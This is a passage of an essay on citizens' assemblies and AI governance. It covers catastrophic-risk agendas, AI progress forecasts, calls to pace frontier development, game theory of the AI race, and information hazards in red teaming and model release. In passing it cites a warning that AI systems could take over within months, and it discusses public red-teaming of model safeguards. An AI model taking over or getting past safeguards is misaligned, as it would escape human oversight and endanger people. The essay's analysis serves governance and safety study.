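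This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and can direct it at only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions, whose time is limited. A respondent can mark ten problems as serious, while the Swiss assembly had to choose five. A legislature that spent a session on superintelligence might well postpone a law on biased hiring software, and an experiment with headlines cannot rule that out.

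The experiments also give longtermists a reason to care about agendas. If a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe, a full session with experts might raise it more. But greater concern would show only that the session persuaded people. Whether their beliefs became more accurate would depend on whether they also heard the best objections.

### A coalition for assemblies on AI

On 11 February 2025 Missions Publiques, a French organisation that had helped to run the Belgian panel, announced an international coalition to hold citizens' assemblies on AI, with Yale and Stanford as partners. One response among effective altruists was alarm that AI safety would probably come up rarely or in diluted form. The programme of a pilot in Paris mentioned safety only vaguely, and few people outside the United States and Britain work on the subject. On this view, the assemblies would soon tell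 politicians what citizens thought about AI, and there might never be another chance on that scale.

The argument relied on an analogy. If a world assembly on the environment had met in the early 1970s, made air pollution its priority and treated climate change as a problem for the distant future, officials could have cited its conclusions for years to anyone who called for climate action.

This assumes that assemblies are influential enough to end debate on a subject, although the same response doubted that they would lead to strong commitments. Both could be true, because a government may have to spend billions to carry out a recommendation but can quote one for free to justify doing nothing. But a verdict has to be well known before anyone can use it this way. Very few journalists attended the Belgian panel, and its members said they were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media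 had taken.

The fear that citizens would get only one chance to deliberate on AI is more plausible. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide but describes them as slow, expensive and hard to scale. A country might therefore hold one on AI and consider the matter dealt with. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a meeting of experts and interested organisations there recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the UK, which could return to catastrophic risk as the evidence changed.

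Effective altruists responded by proposing several ways to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. Funders could pay for good explanatory videos in many languages, so that some future assembly members would already know the arguments. Researchers could speak in public more often, so that members would think of them when choosing experts to invite. Neither would interfere with an assembly, since members would still decide what to ask and whom to hear.

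Another suggestion was that well-informed people should volunteer as members where the rules allowed it, without hijacking the discussion or sending in large numbers of applications. Even with those limits, this would undermine the sample. The Swiss organisers had 177 volunteers for 40 places. If ten people who knew one another had joined that pool, a simple draw would have given them about two of the places on average. This could not easily have happened in Switzerland, because only people at 7,000 randomly chosen addresses received an invitation, but an assembly that recruits through an open call lacks that protection.

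The coalition and Missions Publiques have since joined the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies on AI. If many communities use the toolkit, its suggested topics and briefing materials may have more influence than any single assembly. Longtermists who want the toolkit to cover catastrophic risk could offer a balanced briefing on it, and people worried about surveillance or working conditions could offer one on those issues.

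Catastrophic AI risk still gets attention in American politics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Landemore's proposed assembly on the pace of frontier AI would also put the subject directly before citizens. But the Swiss assembly's proposals did not include catastrophic risk, despite its prominence in Congress, and the assemblies the coalition originally planned would have met in many countries where the subject is debated less.

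### People who cannot vote

Longtermists also object that most of the people whom extinction would affect have not been born and have no seat in any assembly, a problem that better briefings would not solve. Citizens today might reasonably accept a small risk of extinction to get new medicines within their lifetimes, but people in later centuries would bear most of the loss if it happened.

Counting future generations makes the most difference to decisions about small risks, which are also the hardest to estimate. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths among the living alone. Citizens who believed that figure would have ample reason to act for their own sake. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number falls to 8,000, which is comparable to many ordinary dangers. Counting 100 future people for every living one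 raises the expected loss at that risk to about 808,000 lives.

Advocates of democracy can fairly reply that nobody else represents future people either. Future people do not vote, sit on the boards of AI companies or buy shares. Assembly members, unlike politicians and AI companies, at least have no election to win or product to sell. Longtermists cannot ask future people whether they agree with the claims made on their behalf.

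The organisers of the Belgian panel reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, partly because younger children have no say in politics. This is a small precedent for representing people who cannot vote. Panels cannot recruit people who are not yet born, but some members can speak for them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, researchers asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060, and those groups gave more priority to slow, difficult problems than the others did.

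An AI assembly could assign a few members to represent future people, but those members would not always argue for caution. Future people would lose everything in a catastrophe, and they might also lose a great deal if fear stopped the development of technologies that could protect them from disease or war. The members would also have to decide whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, which philosophers still dispute.

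## Whether deliberation can keep up with fast AI progress

Citizens' assemblies usually take months, and putting catastrophic risk on an assembly's agenda achieves little if the assembly reports after the important decisions. Many safety strategists have short timelines, meaning they expect AI able to transform society to arrive within a few years. They also plan for crunch time, the short period around its arrival when decisions are rapid and hard to reverse.

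### How soon, according to the forecasts

Some of the fastest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%.

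They changed their minds because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

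Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The data show that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam's data leave out Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up research while still needing frequent human help.

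### What changes during a nine-month convention

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes 50% of the time (80% in some versions). METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

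France's Citizens' Convention for Climate took about nine months. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would grow during such a convention by a factor of

2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

If AI could do eight-hour tasks when the members first met, it could do 38-hour tasks, nearly a working week, by the time they finished. With the 5.5-month doubling time that the forecasters had assumed three months earlier, task length would grow by a factor of only 3.1.

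The measure has serious limits. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. They also said that the forecasts depend heavily on whether growth in time horizons will speed up, which people strongly disagree about. Naam adds that the tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

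Some recommendations can stay relevant over a longer time horizon. An assembly's decision about how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable may last for years, but if it decides whether one particular model is safe, a newer model may have replaced that one before the members report.

The assembly is often not the slowest part of the process. This table compares three cases, using the four-month doubling time:

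| Process | Deliberation | Convening to recommendations | Convening to law or vote | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, climate | 150 people, seven weekends | October 2019 to June 2020 | Climate law, August 2021 (almost 23 months) | About 50-fold |
| Ireland, abortion | 99 people, five weekends | October 2016 to April 2017 | Referendum, May 2018 (19 months) | Almost 30-fold |
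| Taiwan, AI and online information | 447 people, one afternoon | One day, 23 March 2024 | Anti-fraud law, July 2024 (under 4 months) | Almost twofold |

In France and Ireland, more than half the time passed after the citizens had finished deliberating. Taiwan moved quickly because its government was already preparing an anti-fraud law.

The meetings take up little of the calendar. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI, and agreed on 35 recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they worked more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. Seven long weekends like the French ones come to roughly 21 days, so an assembly that met full-time could finish in a month. Members would need paid leave and would have less time to discuss what they had heard with family and friends. Even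 so, a panel recruited this way could fit into a much shorter crunch time than the French example suggests.

### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed starting with the fastest method available and replacing its results as slower ones caught up.

1. **Chatbot consultation.** AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months.
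2. **Online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. **Assemblies.** Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The plan relies on the reach of chatbots. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users. For the online stage, Landemore points to a 2022 forum held by Meta and Stanford, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality.

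Mowshowitz suggests a useful test for any plan. It should still work if the crucial events happen in 2027, and not collapse if they happen later. Landemore's plan does fairly well on this test because each stage produces something usable and leaves room for the next. But if AI advances quickly, there may be time only for the chatbot consultation, which is the least trustworthy stage.

Part of the problem is that the AI companies would run the process, asking the public how to govern them and using their own models to summarise the answers. Landemore suggests using several models that debate each other, since their disagreements would leave a record that outsiders could examine. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the process doesn't end up belonging to those companies.

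Chatbot users are also not representative of humanity. Statisticians could give more weight to underrepresented countries and age groups, but weighting can't supply the opinions of people who never use a chatbot. Landemore accepts their exclusion as a temporary problem that later stages would correct. A cheaper safeguard would be to put the same questions to a random sample in each country, by phone or in person, and publish how the answers differ.

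Models may distort the answers too. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. She would therefore report results by region, so that disagreements such as those between Western and African priorities remain visible, and have people check the text in the online stage.

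The constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips, but other governments would have to impose those penalties. The declaration is also a discouraging precedent for moving quickly. The United Nations adopted it in 1948, but the treaties that made most of its rights legally binding did not come into force until 1976.

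Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* supports Landemore's case for consulting the public by adding that companies build AI from the public's own information. *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to such proposals, arguing that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation and neglects the lasting publics that democracy depends on. Parties, unions and campaign groups already exist, so nobody has to convene them. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the 2026 US midterm elections said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. An election can put immediate pressure on a government, but it gives much less guidance than an assembly on what to do.

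### Preparing before the emergency

Convening an assembly from nothing takes time. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, March 2025) described a permanent global assembly that would begin discussing AI in early 2026. Although the organisation already existed, Patel and Wilson expected preparation to take most of a year.

A standing panel could avoid much of this delay. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne proposes several citizens' juries working in parallel on subjects such as safety and economic change, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. He argues that they could reconvene fast enough to keep up with the technology. His main examples, the French convention and the European Union's citizens' panels, show that ordinary people can handle complex subjects, but not that they can do so at short notice. The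 most recent European panel, which covered AI among other topics, still took three months, according to *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* in The Brussels Times.

If a federal body recalled the members of Frazier's proposed council, they would already be trained. The power to recall them matters a great deal at the current pace of AI progress, because with a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow 64-fold over a two-year term.

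An assembly could also set the limits of emergency action in advance, as proposed in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. For example, it might decide that if AI doubles the speed of a company's research, the company must stop training more powerful models until outside evaluators have examined the consequences. The rule would then apply without another meeting.

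Such a trigger needs a clear measurement and an independent person to announce it. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. After METR's report, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that from her reading "it looks like" Anthropic had already crossed it. If a company can dispute whether it has reached a threshold, it can keep working during the dispute.

AI agents that argue on people's behalf, like those in Habermolt, could deliberate overnight. But most people would have no opinion about a new danger, so their agents would be guessing. The AI companies under scrutiny might also have built the models behind the agents.

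### The September calls to pace the frontier

The other way to make time for deliberation is to slow AI development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction.

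In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but that racing pushes teams to skip steps in oversight. He also said some colleagues shared his worries but had come to accept the race as a given.

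On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries and, where possible, coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

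Amodei said that companies in democracies could not slow down by more than America's lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. Altman later stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition".

Audrey Tang wanted to slow only some kinds of AI. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records an interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation tools, which people know to be safe, should keep accelerating, and that computing power that would go to systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should go to the safe ones instead.

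### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

On 23 September Landemore and Tang compared the race to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt to explain why the companies could not simply agree to slow down. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after he stops trusting the others to stay.

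Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace themselves or race. These invented payoffs, with company A's first in each cell, make a stag hunt:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pace, it does better by pacing too (4 rather than 3). If it expects B to race, it does better by racing (2 rather than 0). With these payoffs, A should pace if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pace.

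Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. Only the reward for racing alone needs to change:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by racing, whatever B does, even though both would be better off if both paced. Proof that B will keep its promise doesn't help, because A would still gain by racing. The companies would need an outside authority to punish whoever raced. In the stag hunt, reliable information about each other could be enough.

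Whether a company faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose pacing together is worth 4, while racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, so the company faces a prisoner's dilemma. At a 30% risk, it is worth 3.5, so the company faces a stag hunt. Two executives with the same rivals could therefore disagree about which game they are in. This somewhat strengthens Forethought's case for better-informed leaders, since persuading them of a real danger could make an agreement easier to keep.

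The public statements in September are weaker evidence for a stag hunt than they look. In both tables, a company that plans to race still gains if its rival paces, so it also has a reason to call for pacing. Letting evaluators into the building is better evidence because it requires a company to give something up, and others can see whether it happened.

The stag hunt seems a reasonable description of the race between American companies, but it is harder to defend as a description of the race between governments. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, saying "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning". A government that would rather win than slow down together with its rival is not in a stag hunt, and assurances about China's restraint would not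 persuade it to slow down. Landemore and Tang recognise that the two races are linked, since companies cite China as their main argument against binding rules.

The American government has also changed the companies' incentives. Austin writes that Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, then signed a voluntary accord with them on 29 September that allows regular meetings on safety standards. Companies had complained that competition law prevented such cooperation. Austin suspects that the government could still use that law against any agreement it dislikes, particularly one to slow development.

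### An assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang argue that the parties in a stag hunt need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every party believes. They think inside evaluators could provide the verification. But if the companies engage the evaluators and set the danger thresholds themselves, a rival has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be their independent citizens' assembly, which would represent all of humanity.

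Assurance matters more as the number of companies grows. Suppose one defector is enough to ruin the hunt, as in the parable, and a company has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do so is only 59%, below the two-thirds needed in the example. If good monitoring raised each rival's chance to 95%, the chance that all five keep their word would rise to 77%, and pacing would become the better choice.

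The members could not inspect a model themselves. They would have to question the evaluators, judge whether the thresholds were strict enough and report publicly whether each company had kept to them. They would need to be a standing body, because if a verdict took nine months, the public would have no assurance while it waited.

It is also uncertain whether both superpowers would believe them. A 100-person assembly that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might object to these numbers and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

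The companies are building an alternative more quickly. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. A federal agency with legal powers oversees that body, but nobody would oversee the new one. An assembly could scrutinise the authority in public but could not fine a member or stop a release.

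OpenAI has since published figures on how the "perplexity" of its models had improved and asked other companies to do the same, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The figures would give companies something concrete to compare, but they cover only the initial stage of training and would not reflect gains from later stages, which could be large.

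### Pausing first

Some people would deliberate only after a pause in AI development. In late November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that how humanity acted over the next year would have great consequences. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied that companies should immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate an international deal with China, so that society could "deliberate broadly about how to proceed", as Common Dreams reports. DemocracyNext takes a milder view, suggesting in *AI Governance* that deliberation may itself be a way to slow things down "just enough" to reach legitimate and safe decisions.

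Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. Another poll found that 86% would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Respondents to both polls answered quickly and may not have considered what China would do.

Biology has an encouraging precedent. In the 1970s, scientists who had learned to combine the DNA of different species paused some of their research to work out how to do it safely. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for such work. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who heard evidence for months and then allowed the research with safeguards. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits the clear rules with helping to make Cambridge a centre of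 the biotechnology industry.

The board could take its time because the city had asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments until the board reported. Cambridge was deciding only what happened within its own borders, so it did not need Moscow's agreement. The US government could ask American AI companies for a similar pause, but on Amodei's reasoning it could last only as long as their lead over China. An assembly that wanted a longer pause would need China to pause as well.

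## Public openness against secrecy about dangerous information

An assembly that checked whether AI companies were keeping their promises would need to know what the companies' systems can do. Some of that knowledge could help someone cause a disaster. AI safety strategists have a theory of when true information is dangerous, while Audrey Tang, the best-known advocate of digital democracy, has spent years publishing as much as possible.

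### When true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. It lists about thirty kinds, some as minor as learning the result of a football match before watching the recording. For AI, the most important are instructions for causing harm, security details and knowledge that speeds up a race.

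The clearest example of dangerous information is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But a general idea may be enough for a skilled person, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. A company that announces that its model can help design a weapon therefore reveals dangerous information even if it withholds every detail.

Security details, such as which of a company's safeguards failed a test, help attackers. Drawing attention to a weakness can help them even if the facts are already public, because it saves them from searching through many possibilities. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus their discussions on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to attackers. An assembly on catastrophic AI risk would face this problem because it would have to discuss those vulnerabilities.

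In Bostrom's example of a military research race, the leading country cannot keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. Inventing faster won't widen its lead, but it will bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner. The leader may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. In AI, publishing a better training method helps rivals catch up. If American companies can pause only for as long as their lead over China lasts, as Amodei argues, each method they publish also leaves less time for public debate.

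Bostrom also warns that secrecy breeds corruption, that insiders gain status from access to secrets, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Clumsy suppression can backfire, as when Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, made it a bestseller. He suggests that one possible response to information hazards is to give outsiders and democratic processes more influence over what scientists research, and another is to defend free inquiry despite its dangers. He doesn't choose between them or estimate how common the hazards are, so his paper leaves open who should decide what stays secret.

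### What Tang publishes

Tang made openness a condition of working in Taiwan's government and published everything from the meetings Tang chaired, including drafts that the freedom of information law allows officials to withhold. Participants first had ten working days to edit the transcript. By Tang's count, the archive grew to cover more than 1,000 meetings with 4,700 people. As a minister, Tang also held weekly office hours when anyone could talk with Tang on the record.

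In the University of Oxford's podcast *AI and Democracy* (2025), Tang says that governments have to trust the public before the public will trust them. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with CBS*, the interviewer asked whether openness made Taiwan more vulnerable to China. Tang replied that foreign interference mainly tries to make people hate one another. If journalists of every party can see how officials reached a decision, there is less suspicion to exploit. This answer is plausible for political disputes, but it does not cover military secrets or weaknesses in government computers.

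In 2017, Tang told iWitness News that "by my own volition" Tang took no part in national security discussions and handled no confidential material. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang later signed confidential documents, using encryption, as head of a ministry responsible for cybersecurity.

Tang has also let others limit what gets published. Before talking to OpenAI, Tang promised to publish no recording and to let the company remove anything sensitive from the transcript. Tang and Plex, a writer on AI safety, agreed to publish their conversation only once both were happy with the text. In that conversation, Tang accepted that describing some possible futures in too much detail might help bring them about, which is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

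Tang's practice therefore conflicts with Bostrom's theory less than the phrase "radical transparency" suggests, because it makes the reasoning behind decisions public but leaves many secrets alone. Even this openness may discourage frank debate. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve, which found that members voiced less dissent after the bank began to publish detailed transcripts of its policy meetings. The quality of debate also seemed to fall. Ten days of editing may reassure a nervous official, but someone who expects publication may never raise an awkward point. Tang says other officials record whole meetings only for controversial issues, where the parties distrust one another and want proof that nobody has made a backroom deal.

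### What "open" can mean

People who call for open AI may want quite different things:

| What is open | What outsiders can do | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model | Nobody can recall it |
| Evaluations | Check or repeat the tests | Questions and results may reveal dangerous abilities |
| Decision procedure | See who decides, and by what rule | Lobbyists may put pressure on the people who decide |
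| Reasons | Judge whether the decision fits the evidence | An explanation may give away a test result |

Publishing a model's weights and evaluations is much more dangerous than making the decision procedure public. A society can therefore be open about who decides, and mostly open about why, while keeping the weights and some test results private.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, find a similar confusion over the word "democratise". AI companies use it to mean letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, sharing the profits, or sharing influence over decisions. These aims can conflict, because the public might decide to restrict a technology, as societies do with some medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance should take precedence, and that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say so.

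Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the company made that decision itself. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, objected to an unelected body controlling such powerful technology. Seger and colleagues point out that he was defending the release and did not address who should make such a decision. By contrast, an assembly could hear evidence in public and vote to keep a model private. The scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose measures who decides, so a company could reach a high level on it without releasing any weights.

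Companies can also restrict access to a model without hiding it completely, by letting people use it only through the company's servers, approving each user, or publishing some parts and withholding others. These limits don't always hold. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them a week later. Google withheld the code for a technique that imitates artistic styles, and one person reproduced the technique in 11 days.

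### Cybersecurity or non-proliferation

Tang's real disagreement with many safety strategists is about how to test and release AI systems. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with OpenAI*, from 2023, Tang argues for thinking about frontier AI as a cybersecurity problem and not only as a problem of non-proliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The case for the cybersecurity model goes like this:

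1. Every complex system has flaws that its makers have missed.
2. A large and varied group of outsiders will find more of them than a few employees.
3. Outsiders who find a flaw will report it privately, so that the makers can repair it before attackers use it.
4. The makers can repair it quickly, and society can absorb the damage in the meantime.

If so, companies should invite outsiders to attack their models, a practice called open red teaming. Tang wants the leading companies to test one another's models and the public to join in, as they do when software companies pay for bug reports. A neutral body would help developers share what they learn, much as the CVE system catalogues known software flaws. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in a public exercise, run with the US standards agency NIST, to test the safeguards of three language models. The organisers had invited lawyers and ethicists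 as well as programmers.

Companies' own tests have been less open. The researcher Mario Fritz complained about this to Tang in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs. He added that outsiders can still learn something about closed models by attacking open ones, because some of the attacks work on both. Malicious attackers can also learn about closed models this way.

The non-proliferation model rests on different premises:

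1. Above some level of ability, a system can help someone cause harm that nobody can repair.
2. A single misuse may be enough, so finding and fixing flaws afterwards is too late.
3. Few organisations can build such a system, so governments can realistically control it.
4. Most of the benefits don't require everyone to have it.

It follows that a few organisations should hold such systems under strict supervision. Seger and colleagues support the fourth premise with the example of an AI drug-discovery tool. Fairly few people would benefit from using it directly, and someone could misuse it to find new toxins. If approved researchers ran it under controlled conditions, everyone could still have the medicines. The leak of LLaMA and the copying of Google's technique count against the third premise, at least for small models and published ideas.

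Adding testers raises both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance that someone will misuse what the testing reveals. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw and, separately, a 0.5% chance of being willing to misuse the results. Ten testers would have about a 10% chance of finding the flaw and a 5% chance of including at least one person willing to misuse the results. With 500 testers, those chances rise to about 99% and 92%. The larger group is clearly better if the company can repair the flaw within a day, but ten carefully chosen testers are better if the testing reveals how to start an epidemic.

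| Danger | Repair after discovery | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias against a religious group | The developer can retrain the model | Cybersecurity, in public |
| A way past the safeguards of a chatbot on a company's servers | The company can usually fix it for everyone at once | Cybersecurity, with a private report first |
| The same flaw in a model that people have downloaded | Nobody can fix every copy | Non-proliferation, before release |
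| Skill at finding flaws in software | Software owners can fix them, though some are slow | Cybersecurity, if defenders get the model first |
| Help with biological weapons | Nobody can withdraw the knowledge, and vaccines take time | Non-proliferation |
| A training method that speeds up AI | Nobody can withdraw it | Non-proliferation, though methods are easy to copy |

Tang partly agrees, saying that open source does not make AI safer by itself and must be combined with private reporting of flaws and joint testing. Tang also thinks companies hold back their best models partly because most democracies aren't ready for them, and suggests publishing the parts that help with defence. One example is the reward model, which is used to train a chatbot to give answers people prefer. Communities could use it to adapt a chatbot to their needs, and Tang argues that this would not make the underlying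 system more capable.

In September 2026 Tang took a stricter line, telling Japanese television that every check on AI must be "thoroughly open and transparent", according to SayIt. Tang thinks this is easier for a system with a single purpose, such as folding proteins, than for one that can do anything. But a completely open check for biological weapons risks would reveal the dangerous information. The principle could still apply if companies published their testing methods and overall results but withheld the model's answers.

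### Citizens and a dangerous model

Suppose testers find that a new model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a government asks a citizens' assembly whether the company may release it.

If the organisers disclosed everything, anyone could check whether the danger was real, but the evidence would include the instructions that the assembly might want to keep from the public. That rules out full disclosure for a model's biological abilities. For cyber abilities, the organisers could publish the evidence once software owners had fixed the flaws the model found.

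Summary briefings would leave out the model's answers, but members would still learn what they need to know: how much the model helped people without special training, how often its safeguards failed, how much harm the testers thought plausible, and who would benefit from a release.

The writer of a briefing can slant it. American courts have a similar problem in trials involving classified documents. A judge can let prosecutors use a summary in place of a document if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. An assembly could have two experts with full access, one chosen by the company and one by its critics. Both would have to approve the summary, and a judge would settle disputes. The experts would have to keep the summary general, since naming the stage of an attack at which the model helped most would show attackers where to use it.

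The third option is to show members everything and bind them to secrecy, as American courts do with grand juries, which decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. A trial jury usually hears the evidence in open court, so the public can judge its verdict, but a grand jury hears it in private. The prosecutor presents the evidence and the suspect has no right to reply, which helps to explain why grand juries nearly always approve the charges. A secret jury on AI would be just as dependent on whoever presented the evidence unless it had an expert critic in the room.

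Larger groups are also more likely to leak. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking something, a jury of 12 would have an 11% chance of a leak, and an assembly of 100 would have a 63% chance. Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes a person a target. Foreign spies or rival companies might bribe or threaten jurors. Security vetting would reduce these dangers, but it would exclude some people and put others off, so the jury would no longer mirror the population.

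The best arrangement probably combines public rules with a secret jury. A public assembly, working from summaries, would decide in advance how much help with weapons a model may give and who may use a model that exceeds that limit. A small, vetted jury would then judge whether a particular model exceeded the limit, and would publish its vote and its reasons without the dangerous details. The public would have to trust the jury about the facts, but could see the rule and object to it. Some information would still escape, because if a release were refused, everyone would know that the testers had found something.

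### Restricted access and inside evaluators in 2026

*Beyond the Binary*, published in February 2026, reports that safety practices for advanced models whose weights anyone can download differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no common standard for deciding when or how to release a model openly. It proposes tiers of release, in which a model becomes more open only as its developer assesses the risks and demonstrates safety.

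Tiers are a sensible response to the danger, but someone has to assign models to them and decide who gets access to the restricted ones. If a company limits a model's riskiest abilities to customers it has approved, it may well prevent misuse. But it also decides, without any democratic process, which banks, hospitals and governments get the stronger defences, and those left out can't check whether the danger justified excluding them. Seger and colleagues suggest that a democratic process could itself choose to restrict access, for example by licensing particular organisations to use or study high-risk systems for the public's benefit.

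Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit evaluators, who can tell the public more from inside the companies. METR, for example, publicly estimated how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers could not judge whether the acceleration would last.

Anthropic may have had a good reason, since that analysis could show rivals where to invest, but outsiders can't tell this from a wish to avoid embarrassment. The evaluators could make the reason clearer by deciding on the redactions themselves or having a third party review them, and by labelling each one as protection against attackers, rivals or a breach of privacy. Readers would then know what kind of harm the company claimed to be preventing, and that someone independent had agreed.

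## Mutual suspicion between participatory technologists and longtermists

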